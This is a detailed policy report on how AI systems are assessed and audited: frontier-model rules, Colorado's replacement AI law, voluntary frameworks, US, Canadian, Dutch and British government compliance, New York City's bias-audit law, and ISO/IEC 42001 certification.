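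The act has separate rules for the most powerful models. They apply if a model was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, is state of the art, and could cause widespread harm. The developer must assess risks such as misuse and loss of control, and update the assessment every quarter. The assessors may work for the developer but must be independent of its development, business and marketing teams. The developer must also send documentation to the ministry within three months of determining that the rules apply to a model, and report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it.

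Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, has stricter written requirements. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. A recognised outside body must assess those on a list set by the prime minister, but providers may assess the others themselves. Brazil's Senate had passed an AI bill, but it was still before the Chamber of Deputies when Park wrote.

### How Colorado dropped its assessments

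Colorado's original AI Act, signed in May 2024, would have required companies that use AI for important decisions to run a risk management programme and carry out an impact assessment every year. Companies could have done the assessment themselves or hired a contractor. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 as industry criticism grew. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

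On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It requires no assessments or audits. Developers must tell their customers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, and what its known limitations are. Businesses that use the system must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain what part the system played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

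Colorado's new law covers a wide range of systems. It applies whenever a score or ranking is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so the hiring tool would still be covered if recruiters read every CV alongside its score. The law covers more companies than California's rules do, but requires less of them.

Colorado now relies on complaints and lawsuits instead of assessments. Under existing discrimination law, a court can hold both the developer and the user of a system liable, in proportion to their fault. Holland & Knight (2026) highlight a provision that voids contract clauses shifting one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other. This gives a careful vendor a reason to test its tool even though the law no longer requires it. But a rejected applicant would have to suspect discrimination and prove it, and could not tell from a rejection letter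 how the tool scored other applicants.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, but companies will usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in 2026–27, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Colorado's general privacy law still requires assessments of some risky profiling, but its definition of a consumer excludes job applicants.

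### Voluntary frameworks

The best-known voluntary framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It organises the work into four functions:

- **Govern**: decide who is responsible for AI risks and what level of risk is acceptable.
- **Map**: describe the system, its purpose and the people it could affect.
- **Measure**: test and track the risks.
- **Manage**: decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and keep watching.

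For the hiring tool, the provider might name an executive who can halt a release (govern), record that people with career breaks could lose out (map), compare scores for otherwise identical CVs (measure), then change the model or withdraw a feature (manage). The company ends up with policies, a record of risks, test results and perhaps a "profile" comparing its current practice with its goals. NIST does not review these or issue a certificate. The framework recommends regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, so a company can follow it fully without involving an outsider.

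State law can give companies a reason to adopt the framework. Colorado's original act offered a defence to companies that followed it and corrected their own violations. Texas offers a similar defence in an AI law that took effect in January 2026.

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022. It provides software as well as guidance. A company answers questions about its procedures and runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability. The toolkit then generates a report, and the company decides whether to show it to anyone. AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. The original tests suited conventional models that classify or predict, so Singapore later added a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for language models.

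Singapore also tried external testing in its 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested real applications rather than models in isolation. The participants volunteered, so the pilot shows that such testing is feasible, but not that it is common.

Britain is trying to build a market of outside assessors without requiring anyone to hire them. Its 2023 white paper on AI regulation rejected fixed risk levels for whole sectors or technologies. The government's September 2025 roadmap focuses on assessors' competence and proposes a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, guidance on the information companies should give them, and an £11 million fund for new assessment methods. Better assessors would help companies that already want an assessment, but would do little about those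 that would rather avoid one.

The AI law Japan passed in 2025 promotes research and use, and relies on government guidance instead of penalties. Separate guidelines for business include checklists that companies can use to assess themselves. India concluded in its November 2025 guidelines that existing laws and sectoral regulators can deal with AI for now, so it doesn't need a separate AI law. Australia published a voluntary safety standard with ten "guardrails" in September 2024 and considered making similar ones compulsory for high-risk uses. It replaced the standard with simpler guidance in October 2025, and that December it chose in its National AI Plan to rely on existing laws.

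It is hard to tell how many companies follow these frameworks, because nobody has to report using them. In 2024, the Australian government's National AI Centre commissioned one of the few surveys of actual practice. It covered 413 executives responsible for AI in their organisations, and the researchers scored each organisation on 38 responsible practices. While 78% of the organisations believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, the scores supported this in only 29% of cases. The average organisation had adopted 12 of the practices. These figures may be too favourable, since executives described their own organisations and nobody inspected them. The survey also measured good practice in general, not use of a particular framework, and it came out at the same time as the voluntary standard, so it can't show whether the standard helped.

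A 2024 British government study found 524 firms offering AI assurance, but this figure does not show how many companies bought an assessment or what the assessors examined.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Compulsory? | Who assesses | Outsider required? | Results published? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | Yes, for services that could shape public opinion | The provider, then the regulator | Yes, the regulator | Only the name and filing number | Removal of the service |
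| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes, but companies need only attempt the impact assessment | The company | No | Main points of the company's plans | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |
| California, privacy rules | Yes | The company | No | No | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Notices and records only | Nobody | No | No assessment to publish | Up to $20,000 per violation |
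| US, NIST framework | No | The company | No | If the company wishes | None |
| Singapore, AI Verify | No | The company, or a tester it hires | No | If the company wishes | None |
| UK, assurance roadmap | No | An assessor the company hires | No | If the company wishes | None |
| Japan, business guidelines | No | The company | No | If the company wishes | None |
| Australia, adoption guidance | No | The company | No | If the company wishes | None |
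| India, governance guidelines | No | The company | No | If the company wishes | None |

None of these ten frameworks requires a company to use an independent assessor. China's regulator is independent of the companies it examines, but it also decides what their chatbots may say. Vietnam's law does require outside assessors, but only for systems on the prime minister's list.

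## Do governments carry out the AI assessments they set for themselves?

Governments also set assessment rules for their own use of AI, and they often fail to follow them. In the 2025 US federal inventory, more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation lacked some of the required risk information. Dutch auditors found in 2024 that public bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they used. Compliance is easier to measure for governments than for companies, because several governments publish lists of their systems and have auditors who can demand the files. But agencies fill in these lists themselves, and a blank entry doesn't prove that no assessment was done.

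### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2019, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support a decision about someone, such as whether to grant a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The department completes it at the design stage and again before launch, then publishes the final result. This is a first-party check, although the Secretariat oversees compliance.

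Answers about risk can add up to 169 points, and answers about mitigation can add up to 77. If the department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, it can take 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels the system is assigned.

Suppose a department wants software to sort applications for a disability benefit. The software's risk scores are 12 out of 22 for the project, 9 out of 17 for the system, 9 out of 15 for the algorithm, 6 out of 8 for the type of decision, 28 out of 52 for the impact on people and 26 out of 55 for the data. The total is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is Level III. The department has 60 mitigation points, or 78%, which is below the 80% threshold for a deduction. Two more points would lower the risk score to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II.

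The duties increase with a system's impact level. Peer review starts at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and an appendix to the government's directive lists the other duties.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The software | No special approval |
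| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The software | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In the example, two extra points for mitigation would let the department remove the person who makes the final decision. The department also chooses the peer reviewer, who may be an academic, an official from another public body or a paid contractor. Staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On questions about risk, a department that knows little about its system may therefore get a lower impact level than one that has studied it carefully.

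Departments do publish assessments. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment, transport and veterans' departments and the national police among those that have used the process. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes one published assessment of software that flags air cargo that might contain explosives.

However, there are far fewer assessments than AI systems. By April 2024, the government had published fewer than 20, while researchers at Western University in Ontario had found nearly 300 federal projects that used AI. The government's register, launched in November 2025, listed more than 400 systems.

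Much of this difference may be legitimate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies only to systems in production that help make administrative decisions about clients, so a translation tool for staff needs no assessment, and neither does a system still in testing. To calculate a compliance rate, somebody would have to check which systems in the register affect decisions about people.

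### The US rules for high-impact AI

The American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21, applies to "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. For each one, the agency must:

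- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the system for harm
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment compares the system's expected benefits with the agency's existing process. It also covers data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and when the agency will reassess the system. A reviewer who had no part in developing the system must comment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The reviewer works for the same agency, so the review is not a third-party check.

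The testing may be even less independent. An agency that can't see a vendor's code, model or data may test the system by querying it, or it may send test data to the vendor and accept the results the vendor returns.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renews it every year and publishes a summary. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The intelligence agencies don't have to follow these practices.

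Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were complying. If a high-impact use fell short, they had to stop using it.

### What the US inventories show

The 2025 US federal inventory, which leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, lists about 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies. The agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Brookings of the uses already deployed, found that more than 85% were missing risk information.

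*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a private website built from OMB's data, shows that agencies reported a completed impact assessment for 37 of the 445 uses and one in progress for 91. They gave no answer for the other 317. They reported an established appeal process for only 16 uses. These figures probably understate compliance, because some of the 445 uses were not yet in operation and the data may not include updates that agencies posted around the April deadline.

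For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about that deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of all high-impact uses, filled in the compliance fields for the 90 it had deployed. It also retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped anything that fell short. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which together have 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, did not reply and had posted no update. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs officers take during law enforcement operations.

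FedScoop found that agencies were rarely using waivers. The one it describes, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is for a document search tool that was not classed as high-impact. The scarcity of waivers is not good evidence of compliance, because agencies can more easily avoid the requirements by leaving the fields blank or deciding that a use is not high-impact.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept 175 of the riskier ones in the strict category, moved 32 out of it and moved eight others into it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which helped FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

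Some reclassifications are easy to defend, such as the Department of Energy's decision to remove the high-impact label from two general office assistants made by Microsoft. But the "principal basis" test also lets agencies exempt systems that affect people directly. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A federal hospital that used the CV-scoring tool to help its recruiters might therefore not have to assess it.

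### What US auditors found in the files

The inventories list only what agencies choose to enter, but auditors can check the entries against internal records and interview staff. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, auditors found that some systems were missing from the inventory and some paperwork was missing.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the 126 active AI uses on the IRS's internal list in June 2025. The list left out several AI tools that officials said contractors supplied to help build criminal cases. A system that looks for possible insider threats was not listed until June 2025, although work on it had begun in November 2022. The IRS agreed with all eight of the GAO's recommendations.

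In September 2026, the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) looked for records of how staff had tested the data behind high-impact AI. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that only one of five cases had any testing documents. Managers replied that they had done the checks but had not prioritised documenting them or setting standard procedures. That may be true, but without records nobody else can judge whether the checks were adequate. The IRS has since agreed to standardise this work and promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use as of November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

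The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, had no process for identifying high-impact AI. Its AI inventory omitted a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers argued that the pilot was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent, but the agency's inspector general disagreed. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations and said it was still building its governance structures. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024.

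The GAO found that Homeland Security's January 2026 AI inventory contained the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the entries give little detail on how well the immigration enforcement tools perform.

### The Netherlands and Britain

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, examined nine algorithms in depth against a set of basic requirements. Three passed, and the six that failed included one that the police used to predict where crimes would happen.

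In 2024, the court surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only about 5% of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. The survey relies on what the organisations reported and shows only whether an assessment existed. The 2022 audit is better evidence of quality, but it covered nine algorithms, too few to represent the whole government.

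Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record for certain algorithmic tools. A record describes how a tool works, its risks and which impact assessments the department has done, but it isn't itself an assessment. The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would be compulsory. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. We can't calculate a compliance rate from that number without a list of the tools that should have a record.

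### Why the gaps persist

The unclear definition of high-impact AI is a large part of the American problem. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, since it usually informs a person who then decides. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover many more systems, including some that hardly matter, but agencies would find it harder to dispute whether a system counts. In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under OMB's memo but that they had decided were not.

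Deadlines help, but they don't ensure that governments carry out their assessments. Dutch public bodies had no general deadline for assessing the risks of their AI when the Court of Audit surveyed them, and the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment won't become compulsory until December 2027. American agencies had a deadline and a year's notice of it, and many of the required practices had applied to them since March 2024 under President Biden. Some switched systems off or completed their records around the deadline, but others missed it.

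The American rules require an agency to stop using an AI system that doesn't comply. But the agency has to enforce this requirement itself, and it often wants to keep the system running. The GAO and the inspectors general can publish findings and make recommendations, but they can't order an agency to stop using a system.

Agencies also lack staff. The IRS group that runs much of the agency's AI work told the GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time. Brookings counted 160 federal advertisements for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025, compared with 318 in 2024 alone. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person overseeing AI (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Staff shortages are a plausible reason for late assessments and weak monitoring,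 but a poorer excuse for leaving a system off the inventory, because listing a system takes much less work than assessing it.

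## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023, but few employers have published one. Researchers who spent hundreds of hours looking for audits from the first 16 months found 44 reports. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the employers without a published audit broke the law. The city agency that enforces it relied mainly on complaints and received very few. No fine appears to have been made public by early December 2026. The law, Local Law 144 of 2021, was the first anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI.

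### What employers must do

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or a promotion in the city. They may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Employers and agencies must post a summary of the results on their website. They must tell candidates beforehand that they use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

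The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, wrote rules that limit this to three situations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists them: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Suppose the hospital group hired nurses in New York and gave the CV score the same weight as a recruiter's rating. On a literal reading, it would need no audit, but if it gave the score slightly more weight, it would need one every year.

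The auditor can't be a business that uses or develops the tool, and can't have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, although one of them normally pays for the audit. The agency's first draft of the rules would have let employees of those businesses do the audit if they had not worked on the tool. DCWP's *Hearing Transcript Automated Employment Decision Tools* records a speaker asking for that option back, arguing that insiders know the systems best and that the audit industry was still new. The final rules, adopted in April 2023, did not include the option.

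The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although discrimination law still applies. Employers face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to get an audit, publish it or notify candidates.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates an **impact ratio**, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 0.40 and 0.30. The women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75.

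That is below 0.8, the benchmark known as the four-fifths rule. Guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio of 0.75 may be able to justify its criteria as relevant to the job, and even a ratio of 0.85 doesn't rule out losing a discrimination case. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule, but it requires the figures needed to apply it.

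If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the law requires the auditor to compare only the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap further up the ranking. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the hospital group, and 270 of the men and 230 of the women score above the median. The rates are 0.54 and 0.46, which gives women a ratio of 0.85. But if the hospital group interviews only the top 50, and 35 of them are men, the interview rates are 0.07 and 0.03, and the ratio is 0.43.

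The ratio also doesn't measure how well the tool identifies good candidates. Software that scored a large pool of CVs at random would have ratios close to 1 but wouldn't help the hospital find good nurses. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, so it could miss a tool that gives lower scores to older or disabled applicants. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Selection rates for small groups are unstable, since one extra selection in a group of five raises its rate by 20 percentage points, but leaving these groups out means that the smallest minorities often get no result.

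### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched for bias audits in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might. They checked 391 employers, drawn mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then verified the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

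The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 pages looking for a notice or 19 looking for an audit. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its software.

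It doesn't follow that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. More importantly, an employer may have had nothing to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term **null compliance** for this situation, in which the public can't tell a breach from a lawful absence. They give seven possible explanations when a search finds nothing:

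| What the employer has done | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law doesn't apply | Only if it is wrong |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, as the summary must be conspicuous |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is in scope |
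| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but is keeping it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |

The researchers could therefore count employers that complied, but not those that failed to. A follow-up survey helped only a little. Of the 26 employers that completed it, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which outsiders could not check. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs because of the law.

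Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. That change would remove much of this discretion and give the hospital group and its rival the same duties.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But an employer with a poor result has a reason to hide it, because it could be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a federal lawsuit could cost far more. The researchers know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

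### What the auditors said

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a second study presented at the same 2024 conference, draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Some audit providers said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Some also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. These are impressions from people who sell audits, but they suggest that the first published reports were an unusually favourable selection.

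Many interviewees blamed the law's narrow scope. Participants who had followed the drafting said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. Groves and colleagues also read the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil-society groups repeatedly asked the agency to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the test, and the agency kept it.

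Auditors had trouble getting data because the law makes the employer responsible for the audit, while the vendor often holds the records. Some vendors refused to release data they considered proprietary or sensitive, and non-disclosure agreements also hindered access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The same auditor pointed out that the rules say almost nothing about how to sample the data, so a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

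Even cooperative clients often didn't know their applicants' sex or race. Some argued they couldn't be biased because they had never collected this information. The rules forbid auditors from guessing it, but interviewees said auditors often inferred race and sex from names. One client assumed half its applicants were women because about half the US population is.

The auditors disagreed about what their job was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to fix the problems, some certified that another firm had done the audit properly, and a few did more than one of these. Two interviewees thought that being paid for the audit could compromise independence, and two noted that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others saw no conflict. One said that working closely with clients on their data made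 a better audit possible, which is plausible when many clients lack basic records. But this work also gives the auditor a second source of income from the client, and two participants said it pays better than the audit itself. In some early audits, employers used another of their own departments and treated it as independent.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues built a larger collection, covering July 2023 to early November 2024. It has 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one kind of job. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, but the law may not cover much of that software.

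Eleven firms did the audits, and three of them produced more than half of the reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group did 20% each, and BABL AI did 16%. Companies tended to keep the same auditor. Researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and 11 of the 13 were by the same auditor as before. Only one company is known to have switched. In the other 12 cases, the company could have missed an audit, stopped using the tool or moved the page. These figures cover only public reports, so a firm whose clients keep their audits private would look smaller than it is.

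The results were less favourable than in the Cornell study. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because an audit can report on two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations of these, and a single low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. Some employers therefore publish unfavourable results despite the legal risk.

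However, many of the ratios are unreliable because some applicants didn't state their race or sex. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several, those applicants far outnumbered the rest. For example, suppose that a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, and that the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. The reported ratio is 0.90. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 36 out of 120, or 0.30, and the ratio would be 0.75.

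Gerchick and colleagues repeated this worst-case calculation for the audits that included the number of applicants with missing information. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure is an upper limit, since it is very unlikely that every unknown applicant belongs to the same group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

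A reader often can't tell whose applicants the auditor studied. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit may contain little or none of its own data. Several employers that used HireVue's tools posted some identical figures, probably because their audits used pooled data. If the hospital group relied on a pooled audit, the results might mostly describe applicants to banks and airlines.

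If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, as happened in 16% of the reports. In one case, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, and in another, every group had exactly the same selection rate, so neither result provides much evidence of how the tool treats real people.

Some companies and auditors nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

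### State auditors check the city's enforcement

DCWP was an odd choice to enforce the law. Its commissioner at the time told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The testimony also describes an "education-first approach", and the agency mostly waited for complaints.

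In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had examined 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's office looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

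The 32 companies were also the easiest to check. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits. The review therefore did not cover employers that had published no audit, where the most serious breaches are likely to be. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

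The complaints system barely worked. The state's auditors rang the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. DCWP gave no clear instructions online for making this kind of complaint. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog, puts the number of real complaints at two in two years. Even with a good helpline, a rejected applicant couldn't tell whether the law applied, because that depends on how much weight the employer gave the score, which applicants couldn't see.

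DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked beyond the companies that published audits. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found, so it remains unclear how many were real. It also declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find offenders without them. DCWP said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited.

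The agency has since gained more money, more staff and a tougher commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It is now harder for the agency to blame a lack of resources for not pursuing employers that have published nothing.

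## What does a voluntary AI certificate prove, and how many companies hold one?

A certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the main certifiable standard for AI, shows that a company has procedures for managing its AI and was following them when an auditor checked. It doesn't show that any particular model or product is safe or fair. New York's bias audits, by contrast, measure a tool's results but not how the company manages it. There is no reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but a rough estimate for mid-2026 is 350 worldwide, compared with nearly 100,000 for the information-security standard whose structure the AI standard follows.

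### How a company earns the certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, records and reviews for governing the AI it develops, sells or uses. The standard lists 38 controls under ten objectives, according to the Japanese accreditation body ISMS-AC (2026). The controls cover matters such as data governance and the management of an AI system over its whole life.

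NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, sets out the rules for certifiers. For the company that sells the CV-scoring tool, the process would go like this:

1. The company defines the scope, meaning the products, services and activities that the certificate will cover. The certifier must make sure that this includes all the significant processes and risks.
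2. The company writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies.
3. In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors study the company's documents, including its AI policy and risk assessment, and report on whether it is ready for stage 2.
4. In stage 2, they check whether the company follows its own policies and procedures in practice.
5. If the certifier grants the certificate, auditors return for surveillance audits in the first and second years. They carry out a renewal audit in the third, before the certificate expires.

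The prescribed methods are interviews, observation and a review of records, so an auditor could finish without testing the tool on any CVs. The company can also ask to withhold some material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the company grants access.

*Cyber security e AI* (Savini, 2026) describes common problems that DNV, a large certifier, sees in companies at both stages of the audit. At stage 1, companies have often copied their approach from information security, so they list threats to their data but not the ways their AI could fail to work as intended. Some have no adequate process for impact assessment. At stage 2, many can't connect the risks they identified to the stages of a system's life, or lack measures for deciding whether a system works. DNV sells these audits, but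 the list is specific enough to suggest that its auditors read more than the policy documents.

### How a certified company can sell a biased tool

Suppose the provider's policy is to compare the average scores of equally qualified men and women every quarter and accept any gap below ten points. In March, women score eight points lower. Staff record the result, a manager signs it off, and the tool stays on sale. The auditor finds that the provider followed its own policy, so the provider keeps its certificate even though the hospital group is turning away good nurses because of the tool's scores.

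An auditor might question the ten-point limit, because the audit must confirm that the company has identified the controls it needs. But the auditor has no official figure to hold the company to, and under the certifiers' rules this kind of audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Because buyers could misread the result, the rules also require every certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling, and the company can't put the certification mark on a product or its packaging.

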